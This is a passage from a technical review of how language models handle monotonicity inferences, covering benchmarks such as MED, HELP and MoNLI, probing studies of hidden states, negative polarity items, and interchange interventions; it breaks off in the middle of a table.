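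Wijnholds suggests that negation partly explains the poor results on downward items. In the Dutch training data, negation words occur in 32 per cent of "does not entail" pairs but only 1 per cent of "entails" pairs. In the Dutch MED, they occur in 48 per cent of "does not entail" pairs, 70 per cent of "entails" pairs and 84 per cent of downward pairs. A model that had learned to answer "does not entail" whenever a pair contains a negation would therefore do badly on downward items. By the same figures, the opposite rule, answering "entails" whenever a pair contains one of five common negation words, would score about 61 per cent on the Dutch MED, well above all three models.

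Newer models are still sensitive to negation. *Negation* (2025) compared language models in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian on pairs of inference items that differ in negation. Accuracy and robustness to negation both varied with the language, and larger models sometimes did better.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published MED scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers now rarely use NLI tasks to evaluate large language models, which may be one reason. The evidence about current models therefore comes from similar tests.

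*Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) tested several general-purpose models on simple upward and downward inferences, such as inferring "Jack isn't a dog" from "Jack isn't an animal". All still performed far below human level, and they responded wrongly when a sentence was embedded in a larger one.

Syllogisms are the best evidence of improvement, because many of them are monotonicity inferences that state the relation between the sets as a premise. "No dogs are cats" and "all puppies are dogs" entail "no puppies are cats", since the restrictor of "no" is downward monotone. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Six judged validity correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, and the best group included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B.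 These models also largely ignored whether the conclusion was believable. A model that treated every position as upward monotone could not judge validity this accurately.

*Immediate Inference* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single premises with "all", "no" and "some". In one task, models judged rewordings, such as changing "no birds are mammals" to "no mammals are birds". Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.4 per cent right and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 97.9 per cent. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, got 60.6 per cent.

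In another task, the models had to say what the truth of one sentence implies about another. o3 scored only 77.1 per cent overall. It scored at least 98 per cent on eight of the twelve relations tested, but did badly on the other four, such as that from "all S are P" to "some S are P". Only these four require at least one S to exist. The answer key used Aristotle's definition of "all", which assumes this. By the modern definition, which doesn't, o3 was right to say that nothing follows. But o3 was inconsistent, because it accepted 97 per cent of the inferences from "all S are P" to "some P are S", which need the same assumption.

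Models can also show an upward bias when they have to infer a quantifier's meaning from examples. Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in Large Language Models with Concept Learning Dataset*, gave models 20 statements such as "Alice has 8 of the 15 boxes", each with a yes or no answer to whether Alice had "the desired quantity". That phrase meant either "more than" or "less than" a fraction between one sixth and one half. Two OLMo 2 models, with 13 and 32 billion parameters, did clearly better on "more than", while Qwen3-32B showed little difference between the two meanings. The gap for the OLMo 2 models shrank when the question stated the meaning.

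Wang suggests that "less than" is harder because it contains a hidden negation. But people usually want more of something, so the phrase "desired quantity" may have favoured "more than". The experiment tests whether a model can learn a threshold, not whether it can infer one sentence from another.

Newer models can also be consistently biased towards one answer, as multilingual BERT apparently was. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with expressions like "probably". Most favoured either "yes" or "no" across types of inference, whether or not the inferences were valid. Strong results on syllogisms therefore don't guarantee that a model handles other logical words in the same way.

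### Test items in the training data

MED has been public, with its answers, since 2019, and some of its items come from older linguistics publications and test sets. Current models learn from large parts of the web, so they may well have seen many of the items. A high score on MED today could therefore come partly from memory. Memory can't explain the older models' low scores, because it would have raised them.

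Researchers can reduce this problem by generating new items. *QMFOL* (2026) generates new logic problems with quantifiers and also tests whether changing the topic or adding irrelevant rules affects a model's answers. Jiang and colleagues replaced the nouns in some of their items with meaningless strings. A monotonicity test could do the same by stating that all blickets are daxes and asking whether "no daxes ran" entails "no blickets ran". If a model did much better on MED than on new items of the same form, memorization would be the likely reason.

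Models can still use the other shortcuts on new items. A convincing result would need high scores on both upward and downward inferences, on items with "or" as well as "and", on "few" as well as "a few", and on sentences where the direction reverses twice. A model couldn't score well on all of these by using a rule about sentence length or negation words.

Even then, the model could confuse "at least five" with "at least six" and still answer every item correctly, because the two have the same direction of monotonicity in both arguments. A harder task is to describe a situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false, because that requires the truth conditions of both sentences. *LogicSkills* (2026) included such a task for formal arguments. Ordinary instruction-tuned models judged validity well but were weak at constructing counterexamples, while models trained to reason did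 well at both.

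## Can the direction of monotonicity be read from hidden states?

Researchers train probes to predict the direction of monotonicity from hidden states because test scores can't show whether a model represents it. A model can answer items correctly by using other cues, or answer them incorrectly despite having the information.

### Probes and selectivity

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and a probe had weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 0. If the hidden state of "dogs" in "no dogs ran" is (0.9, 0.4), the total is 2 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.4, so the probe predicts "downward". If the hidden state of "dogs" in "some dogs ran" is (0.1, 0.8), the total is −0.6, so it predicts "upward". Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers fit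 the weights to labelled examples without changing the language model, then test the probe on new examples.

High accuracy may be due to the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. To measure this, they train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. For monotonicity, the labels belong to contexts, which are sentences with a gap:

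| Context | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| There were no __ today | downward | upward |
| Every __ laughed | downward | downward |
| Some __ are allergic to wheat | upward | upward |
| Tom is buying some flowers for __ | upward | downward |

Each context has the same control label whatever word fills the gap. The labels are unrelated to the contexts' meanings, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each context and memorising its label.

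Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels. A probe that scores 90 per cent on the real labels and 85 per cent on the control labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so its success may be mostly memorisation. A probe that scores 84 and 52 per cent on the same two sets has a selectivity of 32 points and is better evidence about the model, despite its lower accuracy on the real labels.

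Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast when they predicted words' parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the control labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. This is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes.

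Selectivity is an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. If a hidden state clearly identifies a word, even a simple probe can learn arbitrary labels for words.

A probe that does well on new examples shows that a simple rule can read the direction of monotonicity, or something correlated with it, from the hidden states, but not that the model uses this information. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in another layer, at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

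### The NLI-XY study

Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, built a dataset called NLI-XY to compare what probes find with how models answer. They did this as follows:

1. They took sentences from MED and HELP and removed the phrase that changes, leaving contexts such as "I did not eat any __ for breakfast". They labelled each context upward or downward.
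2. They collected pairs of nouns or noun phrases, such as "raspberries" and "fruit", and labelled each pair according to whether the first phrase was more specific than the second, more general or neither.
3. They divided the contexts and the pairs into training, development and test sets.
4. Within each set, they put the pairs into the contexts where they fitted grammatically.

The two labels together determine the answer, by the same rules as in other tests of monotonicity inference. Some items are strange, such as the inference from "I did not swim in a person" to "I did not swim in an Irishman", but they still follow these rules.

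The training and test sets share no contexts or word pairs, so a probe can't succeed by memorizing either. There are 2,894 training items and 5,356 test items. The researchers kept the training set small to test how easily a probe could extract the information. Upward and downward contexts are almost equally common in the test set, so guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy.

For each model, Rozanova and colleagues trained 20 linear probes of varying complexity on the final-layer hidden states of both phrases, joined into one vector. They reported the accuracy of the most selective probe, using the kind of control labels shown above. But if they scored the control task on the test set, memorisation could not have helped, because every test context was new. Selectivity would then be little more than accuracy minus 50, and the protection against memorisation would come from keeping the training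 and test contexts separate.

They tested RoBERTa-large and Facebook's related BART-large, both fine-tuned on MultiNLI (MNLI), and a smaller BERT model fine-tuned on SNLI. They then trained a copy of each on half of HELP, keeping its contexts separate from the HELP contexts used in NLI-XY. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Probe for direction | Probe for word relation | MED | NLI-XY |
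|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 59 | 84 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa with HELP | 84 | 76 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| BART | 70 | 64 | 46.5 | 60.6 |
| BART with HELP | 73 | 70 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| BERT | 73 | 51 | 49.4 | 49.1 |
| BERT with HELP | 73 | 51 | 46.1 | 44.8 |

The contrast is clearest in RoBERTa. Before the model was trained on HELP, the probe could usually tell which phrase was more general, but it identified the direction of the context only slightly better than chance. After that training, the probe's accuracy on direction rose from 59 to 84 per cent, and the model's accuracy on MED rose from 46.1 to 78.2 per cent.

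The model's errors before this training fit the probe's result. Models trained only on MultiNLI were consistently right in upward contexts and wrong in downward ones, regardless of which words filled the gap. By the counts in the NLI-XY test set, a model that treated every context as upward would score 60.2 per cent, close to the scores of RoBERTa and BART. The overall scores alone would not show that these models treat every context as upward, because a model that always answered "does not entail" would score 59.5 per cent.

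### Do probe accuracy and test scores go together?

Rozanova and colleagues conclude that their results strongly support the idea that models need an explicit representation of direction to make these inferences. But only RoBERTa shows a large rise in both probe accuracy and MED score. BART's MED score rose by about 31 points, while its probe accuracy rose by only three. After training on HELP, BART and BERT had the same probe accuracy, but BART scored 77.2 per cent on MED and BERT scored 46.1 per cent.

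BERT fits the pattern in one respect, because neither its probe accuracy nor its MED score improved. But its probe accuracy was already 73 per cent, higher than RoBERTa's or BART's before HELP, and its answers were not much better than theirs. So a probe could often read the direction of monotonicity from BERT's hidden states even though the model answered poorly.

However, BERT's answers may be unreliable evidence. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) reports that training on HELP raised the MED score of a BERT model of the same kind from 49.4 to 60.2 per cent. Before this training, the model scored only 41.5 per cent on the development set of SNLI, the dataset it was trained for, and afterwards it scored 25.9 per cent, while guessing would give about 33 per cent. The researchers may have matched the model's answers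 to the wrong labels, in which case its low scores would be poor evidence of what it had learned.

The location of the probe also matters. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) probed a special token at the start of the input whose final hidden state the model uses to choose its answer. The table compares the results with those from probing the phrases themselves.

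| Model | Direction read at the phrases (%) | Direction read at the special token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 59 | 75.4 |
| RoBERTa with HELP | 84 | 87.7 |
| BERT | 73 | 81.1 |
| BERT with HELP | 73 | 82.7 |

RoBERTa's hidden states therefore contained a fair amount of information about direction before it was trained on HELP, but less of it was readable at the phrases than at the special token. Training on HELP added about 12 points at the special token, half as much as at the phrases. This makes it less likely that RoBERTa's earlier errors were simply due to missing information.

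Training on HELP could also have raised both measures without one causing the other. The right answers in HELP depend on direction, so training rewards a model for making direction easy to read from its hidden states, but it also rewards any other rule that gives those answers. RoBERTa scored 97.6 per cent on held-out HELP items with new contexts, almost 20 points above its MED score, so some of what it learned was probably specific to HELP.

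A more direct approach is to teach a model the direction explicitly. In *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions*, Rozanova and colleagues first trained models to label contexts as upward or downward, then trained them on HELP as before. RoBERTa labelled new contexts with an F1 score of 97.6 out of 100 (F1 counts both false positives and missed cases). But it then scored 76.4 per cent on MED, compared with 77.4 for the version trained on HELP alone, so learning to identify the direction apparently added nothing to what RoBERTa had gained from HELP. BERT's score on MED rose from 60.2 to 66.2 per cent, though its accuracy on upward examples fell to 32.6.

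The NLI-XY study is therefore good evidence that training on HELP can make direction easier to read, and that this can accompany better inferences. The study compares three models, one of which may have been scored wrongly, so it can't establish that better inferences require a more readable direction. Causal experiments with NLI-XY, described later, test this more directly.

### Direction or just "no" and "not"?

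A probe could also succeed by detecting particular words. In all the HELP examples that Rozanova and colleagues print, the downward contexts contain "no", "every" or "little", and the upward ones don't. A probe that relied on these words would classify every printed example correctly without any general representation of direction.

Keeping the training and test contexts separate does not prevent this. "There were no __ today" and "There is no time for __" count as different contexts, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set, but a probe that detects "no" will classify both correctly. High selectivity doesn't rule this out either, though a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes it as a sign that hidden states genuinely encode the property in question. Detecting "no" helps with the real labels and hardly at all with random ones, so a probe that did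 only this could be highly selective.

Training on HELP might therefore have taught RoBERTa to carry information about words such as "no" to the nouns they affect. That would also explain the rise in the probe's accuracy from 59 to 84 per cent.

RoBERTa's test scores give some support to this explanation. Training on HELP raised its downward accuracy from 5.3 to 98.7 per cent on MoNLI, a test set whose downward items all contain a simple negation, while its upward accuracy stayed at about 95 per cent. A model could achieve this by reversing its usual answer whenever it saw a negation. On MED, which has a wider range of operators, downward accuracy rose from 25.8 to 86.3 per cent but upward accuracy fell from 82.1 to 64.5. Yanaka and colleagues found a similar trade-off in BERT, which a model that reversed its answer too readily would produce.

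A better control would keep the word the same and change the direction. The blank in "every __ laughed" is downward monotone, but the blank in "every child ate __" is upward monotone, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting "every". Contexts with two reversals would provide the same control for "not".

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that researchers could adapt to monotonicity. The study probed hidden states from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A state's position in the reasoning partly predicted its label, so the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. These probes could use position but nothing else. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls, so they used more than position. The equivalent for monotonicity would be to shuffle directions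 only among contexts with the same operator. If the real probe still outperformed the control, detecting the operator could not fully explain its performance.

Another way is to test a probe on a type of context absent from its training data, as *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) did with five language models.

### Later work on decoder models

In encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, a word's hidden state can reflect words on both sides of it. Most current language models are decoders, in which a word's hidden state can reflect only that word and the ones before it. Nobody appears to have published NLI-XY probes for the leading decoder models, but recent studies have looked for related information about negation and "any".

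Work on negation confirms that hidden states can carry information about a word such as "not" to other positions. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, compared prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with versions without the negation. By layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier could distinguish negated prompts from the others almost perfectly, using the hidden state at the end of "amphibian". Yet the model preferred the right answer for only 50.5 per cent of the negated prompts, compared with 95.2 per cent of the others.

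Adding the negation shifted the model's preference towards the right answer in 97.4 per cent of the pairs, but often not by enough. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in later layers promoted the answer to the prompt without negation, and that blocking some of this attention raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8 per cent. So when probes are accurate but answers are poor, the model may be using the information while other influences outweigh it. The same might be true of encoders that get downward items wrong.

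Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, negated questions with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" They measured how negation changed the hidden state of the prompt's last token, using only cases where the model gave a suitable alternative answer. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 12B, the changes were similar across examples, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean change (1 would mean the same direction). Subtracting the mean change restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. Different forms of negation thus share a signal in the model. But the experiment tested only negation, so it does not show whether this signal also distinguishes the restrictor of "every" from that of "some".

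Even recent commercial models often fail on these questions. When the original answer was right, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated it after negation in about 40 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in about 52 per cent.

*Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (Tang, 2026) provides the best evidence that hidden states encode something more general than negation. "Any" is acceptable in "Tom didn't buy anything", "Did Tom buy anything?" and "If Tom bought anything", but not in "Tom finally bought anything". Tang averaged the hidden states just before the object in each kind of context and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in hidden-state space associated with contexts that allow "any".

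Tang then removed this component from the hidden states of 11 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models were tested on contexts that had not been used to find the component, such as "only Tom bought anything" and "Tom regretted having bought anything". These contexts are downward monotone in a weaker sense, which takes for granted that Tom bought something. In eight of the 11 models, removing the component weakened the contexts' effect on the probability of "any" more than removing random directions did. A detector for "not" can't explain this result, because the new contexts contain no negation.

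This still isn't a direct measurement of monotonicity. Tang took the hidden states just before the model predicted the object, so the component might represent only that "any" is a likely next word. Questions also allow "any", although they are not downward monotone in the ordinary sense. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) found no single mechanism shared by the contexts that allow "any" and "ever", so a model may not process all of these contexts in the same way.

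## Do models treat downward monotone contexts as one class?

"Any" and "ever" can help show whether models treat downward monotone contexts as one class, because the contexts that allow these words often have little in common except being downward monotone. "Ever" is acceptable in "no student has ever complained" and in "every student who has ever complained got a refund". "No" and "every" have very different meanings, but the nuclear scope of "no" and the restrictor of "every" are both downward monotone. "Ever" is unacceptable in "some student who has ever complained got a refund" and in "every student has ever complained", where its position is upward monotone.

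A model that correctly predicts negative polarity items (NPIs) such as "ever" could have learned a separate rule for each context, with one rule allowing "ever" after "no" and another allowing it after "if". To learn these rules, it only needs to have seen the words together often enough. Or it could have grouped the contexts into one class and learned a single rule, which requires it to represent something the contexts share.

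According to *Transformers in the loop* (Bylinina and Tikhonov, 2021), Emmanuel Chemla and colleagues found in 2011 that the inferences a person accepts in a context predict how acceptable that person finds an NPI there. These judgements predicted acceptability better than the context's logical monotonicity did. People recognised contexts with "no" as downward monotone only 72 per cent of the time, and contexts with "at most" 56 per cent.

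### Testing a classifier on a new kind of context

Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) found in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* that an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time, connected NPIs with the contexts that allow them. It also appeared to track how far each context extends. Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) then asked whether LSTMs put these contexts into one class. Their paper, *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, is the main study of this question in language models.

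They trained five LSTMs, each with two layers and about 71 million parameters, on roughly 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Their test sentences came from a collection Alex Warstadt and colleagues built for *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (2019). The collection covers nine kinds of context and pairs each sentence that allows an NPI with a near-identical one that doesn't.

Jumelet and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the NPI to tell the two versions apart. When the training and test data both included all nine kinds of context, the probe was 97 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But it could have reached that accuracy by combining nine unrelated rules, so they also trained it on eight kinds and tested it on the ninth.

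| Kind of context left out | Allows NPIs | Does not allow them | Accuracy on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | no teacher says | some teacher says | 97 |
| "only" | only the boys had | even the boys had | 94 |
| adverbs | a lady rarely | a lady sometimes | 93 |
| embedded questions | wonder whether | say that | 93 |
| "not" | was not saying | was really saying | 91 |
| conditionals | if the dancers see | while the dancers see | 81 |
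| simple questions | did the boy | the boy did | 80 |
| restrictor of "every" | every senator who had | some senator who had | 78 |
| superlatives | the oldest dish that | the old dish that | 66 |

The hidden states therefore have something in common across contexts. A negation detector could explain the results for "no", "not" and perhaps "rarely", but not the 94 per cent for "only".

The evidence about quantifiers is more limited. The collection includes "no" and the restrictor of "every", but not "few", "at most five" or "most". The result for "every" is also weaker evidence than it appears, because "some" is the upward partner of both "no" and "every". A probe could learn from the pairs with "no" that "some" marks an upward context. If it then classified every "some" context correctly and the "every" contexts at chance, it would score 75 per cent, close to the 78 per cent that Jumelet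 and colleagues found.

### Removing NPIs from the training text

Because the probe used hidden states from just before an NPI, it might have detected only that the model expected a word like "any". To test this, Jumelet and colleagues removed every sentence containing one of 40 NPIs from the training text and trained five new models on the rest, so these models could not have learned which contexts allow NPIs.

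The probe was still 95 per cent accurate on all nine kinds together. When it had not been trained on the restrictor of "every", its accuracy on that context was 77 per cent, almost the same as before. The largest drop was for superlatives, from 66 to 57 per cent. So the models had grouped the contexts partly by cues other than NPIs, although the experiment doesn't identify them. The researchers also kept expressions that are only sometimes NPIs, such as "a bit", so some evidence from NPIs may have remained in the text.

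A second filtering experiment tested whether the models had memorised pairs of words. Jumelet and colleagues first measured how often the original models gave an NPI a higher probability in a context that allows it than in one that doesn't. For example, "ever" should be more likely after "every senator who had" than after "some senator who had". They then made nine versions of the training text, each without the sentences in which an NPI came after one kind of expression, and trained three new models on each version. For adverbs, they removed sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but kept ones like "Mary rarely ate cookies".

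A model that had only memorised which words go with "any" would no longer have evidence that "rarely" is one of them, but a model with a general category could still recognise from the remaining sentences that "rarely" belongs with "not" and "no", and so expect "any" after it. The table shows how often the models preferred the right context.

| Kind of context | Full training text (%) | No NPIs after this kind of expression (%) |
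|---|---|---|
| "no" | 93 | 89 |
| adverbs | 88 | 81 |
| embedded questions | 85 | 83 |
| "only" | 84 | 74 |
| "not" | 82 | 69 |
| conditionals | 80 | 65 |
| restrictor of "every" | 79 | 69 |
| superlatives | 76 | 72 |
| simple questions | 72 | 68 |

Accuracy fell for every kind of context, so the models had relied partly on word pairs, but on average they kept about three quarters of their advantage over guessing. The 69 per cent for "every" is stronger evidence of a general category than a comparison with guessing suggests, because a model that only counted which words occur together would have scored below 50 per cent. The filter removed all sentences with an NPI anywhere after "every" but kept ones like "some students did not buy any books", so such a model would have expected "ever" more after "some" than after "every".

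*Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021) examined how the different kinds of context affect one another during training. *Language Models Use Monotonicity* also cites its finding as evidence that models use what they learn about one kind of context to learn related kinds faster.

### Comparing the probe with the model's own weights

The filtering experiments suggest that the models have a general category of downward monotone contexts, but not that they use the information the probe detects to predict NPIs. Jumelet and colleagues developed a ranking method to look for this connection.

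In its final step, an LSTM of this kind scores each of the 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary in the way a linear probe does, with a separate list of 650 weights for each token. The higher the total, the more likely the token. The probe has 650 weights of its own, so Jumelet and colleagues could compare the two directly:

1. For each token, calculate the cosine similarity between its weights and the probe's.
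2. Rank all 50,000 tokens by this similarity.
3. Find the median rank of 11 NPIs, including "any", "ever", "anymore" and "yet".

For the probe trained on all nine kinds of context, NPIs were among the words in the vocabulary whose weights most resembled the probe's. The median rank of the 11 NPI tokens was 9, and the lowest possible median is 6. If the probe's weights had nothing to do with NPIs, the median would be about 25,000.

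Probes trained on a single kind of context matched the NPI weights less closely. The median rank was 16 for "no", 206 for the restrictor of "every" and 14,124 for simple questions. These weights therefore fit what the contexts have in common better than they fit any one context. In the models trained on filtered text, the median rank rose to 622 for "no" and 1,509 for "every", still far better than chance, but the match disappeared for simple questions, where the median rank was 28,670.

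When a model gives an NPI high probability, for whatever reason, its hidden state will tend to match the weights for NPIs. A probe that separates such states from others will then have similar weights, so the low ranks are weaker evidence of a link to monotonicity than they appear. Jumelet and colleagues also only compared weights. They did not change any hidden states, as an interchange intervention would, so they did not test how changing the information affects the predictions.

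### Is the class really about monotonicity?

Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the models use a general notion of monotonicity, but they leave open whether the models represent which inferences downward monotone contexts support. The models might be grouping these contexts by some other property they share.

In the same study, a probe trained on the other contexts classified embedded questions correctly 93 per cent of the time, even though questions are not downward monotone in the ordinary sense. The class in the models may therefore be closer to contexts that allow NPIs than to downward monotone contexts. A stricter test would keep the quantifier the same and move the NPI between its arguments, comparing "every student who has ever complained" with "every student has ever complained". None of the study's nine kinds of pair makes this comparison.

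Different NPIs also have different requirements. *NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy* (DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) lists which contexts allow each of eight English NPIs. "Any" and "ever" are acceptable in all nine contexts it covers, including the restrictor of "all". "Yet" is acceptable with negation but not in that restrictor, so "all of the students who have finished yet" is wrong even though the position is downward monotone. "Exactly", as used in "none of the students have exactly been getting good grades", needs negation. A single rule based on monotonicity would allow "yet" and "exactly" in too many places.

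DeCarlo and colleagues tested 89 transformers, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 576 sentences. They measured how much each context raised an NPI's probability relative to a plain statement, and correlated the results with linguists' judgements. The models matched the judgements relatively well for both "ever" and "exactly", the most restricted word in the study. They had evidently learned something about individual NPIs, in addition to anything they had learned about the class.

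The match also depended on the context. In decoder models, the correlation was mostly above 0.5 for conditionals but close to zero for embedded questions with words like "which". Models did better on contexts that are more common in text. DeCarlo and colleagues suggest that conditionals are easy because the word "if" marks them clearly. This would be expected if models relied partly on separate cues for each context.

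### Differences between quantifiers

Bylinina and Tikhonov tested the transformers BERT and GPT-2 on more quantifiers than Jumelet and colleagues did. They generated 20,000 simple sentences with "any" in the object, such as "some girls crossed any roads", and varied the subject with quantifiers such as "no", "few", "many" and "exactly five". For BERT, they hid "any" and measured the probability the model gave it. For GPT-2, they measured how much less predictable the sentence became when it contained "any".

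Both models favoured "any" more with downward quantifiers than with their upward counterparts ("few" over "many", "fewer than five" over "more than five", and "at most five" over "at least five"). But they did not treat all downward quantifiers alike. They favoured "any" more with "no" than with "few" or "fewer than five", and more with "fewer than five" than with "at most five". Experiments on people had found the same order.

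Models may still treat downward monotone contexts as a single class despite these differences, since people's judgements vary in a similar way and a class can have clear and less clear members. But the differences do show that models aren't following a rule based only on logical direction, because such a rule would treat every downward context the same.

Bylinina and Tikhonov found that both models gave "any" lower acceptability scores as the number in the quantifier rose, although changing "five" to "seventy" does not affect monotonicity. BERT, for example, scored "any" higher after "at least 2" than after "more than 70", both of which are upward monotone, in 94 per cent of comparisons. When they asked people to choose the more grammatical of two such sentences, the 656 participants who passed the checks also preferred the lower numbers. Earlier experiments had not shown this effect, so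 the model results predicted something about people's judgements that monotonicity alone does not explain.

In a preliminary analysis, Bylinina and Tikhonov also found a BERT attention head that linked "any" to words such as "nobody", "without" and "if". A shared head would fit the idea that BERT treats downward monotone contexts as one class, but they examined only attention patterns and did not test whether BERT's predictions depended on the head.

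### Shared representation, different routes

Newer models rarely make mistakes with English NPIs. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 multilingual models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, on pairs such as "have you sent this to congress yet?" and "you have sent this to congress yet". All 12 gave the acceptable English sentence the higher probability more than 98 per cent of the time. A simple model that predicts each word from the four before it scored 62.3 per cent, so nearby words were often not enough. But with so much training text, a large model could reach 98 per cent by learning either one general rule or many separate ones. The benchmark also leaves out conditionals and comparatives.

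Kumon and Yanaka found no single mechanism shared by these contexts. They worked mainly with Pythia 1B, a transformer with 16 layers, and used eight kinds of context, including "no" and the restrictor of "all". In one pair of sentences, "these are all of the students who showed" can continue with the NPI "any", but the version with "some" instead of "all" can't. They replaced one component's output at a time with its output for the other sentence and measured how this changed the NPI's probability.

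Different components mattered in different contexts. Information from "no" reached the end of the sentence in earlier layers than information from other words, and conditionals and superlatives depended most on different components. The method can find a shared mechanism when one exists. In seven constructions with a displaced phrase, such as "the man knows who the teacher liked", the same three attention heads did much of the processing.

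The lack of a shared mechanism does not necessarily contradict Jumelet and colleagues, because different components can detect "no", "if" and "all" and still add the same kind of signal to the hidden state. This explanation fits Tang's finding, described earlier, that a component of the hidden state found using negation, questions and conditionals also affects "any" after "only" in most of the models.

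But Tang's results were also uneven across the class. Averaged over the 11 models, "only" raised the probability of "any" 35 per cent as much as negation did, "the first to" 54 per cent and "regret" 25 per cent. Other language models rated these sentences nearly as acceptable as negated ones, and most of the models preferred them when given a choice of two sentences. Word probabilities thus seem to underestimate what the models have learned about these contexts. Words like "perhaps" had almost no effect on the probability of "any", as linguists would predict.

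The Mandarin word 什么 ("what") can also mean "something", but mainly in contexts that leave open whether an event happened. These include "perhaps", which is not downward monotone. In all 11 models, "perhaps" and similar words made 什么 more likely, with an effect between 0.4 and 2.3 times that of negation. The models had therefore learned a different class of contexts for Mandarin than for English. In just four models, removing the English component weakened the effect of Mandarin negation more than removing random directions did. But in four of the Qwen models, even the component found from Mandarin sentences had no detectable effect, so those models provide little evidence about whether the two languages share a mechanism.

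Recognising which contexts allow "any" also does not mean that a model uses that distinction in inference. In natural sentences, BERT gave "any" a higher probability after "nobody" or "no one" than after "somebody" or "someone" 98 per cent of the time. Yet the BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, described earlier, got most of MED's downward items wrong. Fine-tuning may have weakened the distinction or done little to train the model to use it.

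## Do models use monotonicity to reach their answers?

To find out whether a model uses a distinction that its hidden states contain, researchers change either the sentences or the hidden states and check whether the answer changes as it should.

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two inputs, the base and the source. They copy part of a hidden state from the source run into the base run, then let the model finish. They use a simple algorithm that solves the task to predict what the answer should be if the copied part holds a particular piece of information.

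### MoNLI

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) applied this method to monotonicity. They needed items simple enough for a short algorithm to solve, so they built MoNLI, a set of 2,678 inference items. They took sentences from SNLI, replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one, and used each pair in both orders. For example, "the three children are not holding plants" entails "the three children are not holding flowers", but not the reverse.

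The noun is in the scope of "not" in 1,202 items and is not in the scope of any downward operator in the other 1,476. All the replacement nouns occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar words can't explain a model's errors.

BERT trained on SNLI got 94.4 per cent of the items without negation right and 2.2 per cent of those with it. The two answers are equally common, so guessing would have got about half of each group right. The model was evidently ignoring "not". Training on SNLI does little to discourage this, because only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. But adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference.

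Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT on 1,002 of the negated items and tested it on the other 200, which used different nouns. It scored 90.0 per cent, while its accuracy on SNLI fell only from 90.8 to 90.5 per cent. Memorised noun pairs can't explain this score, but the test was narrow: 152 of the 200 items contained "dog" or "building". Every test item contained "not", so a model that had learned to reverse its answer whenever two sentences differ in one noun would do just as well. Geiger and colleagues do not report how BERT did on the items without negation after this training.

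### Swapping a hidden state

This algorithm solves every MoNLI item:

1. Find the word relation, meaning whether the noun in the hypothesis is more general or more specific than the one in the premise.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
3. Answer "entails" if the result is "more general" and "does not entail" if it is "more specific".

If BERT works this way, some hidden state should hold the word relation before negation reverses it. The next table shows the expected result of copying that state from one input to another.

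| Run | Premise and hypothesis | Word relation | "Not"? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | These are not trees / These are not elms | more specific | yes | entails |
| source | These are pugs / These are dogs | more general | no | entails |
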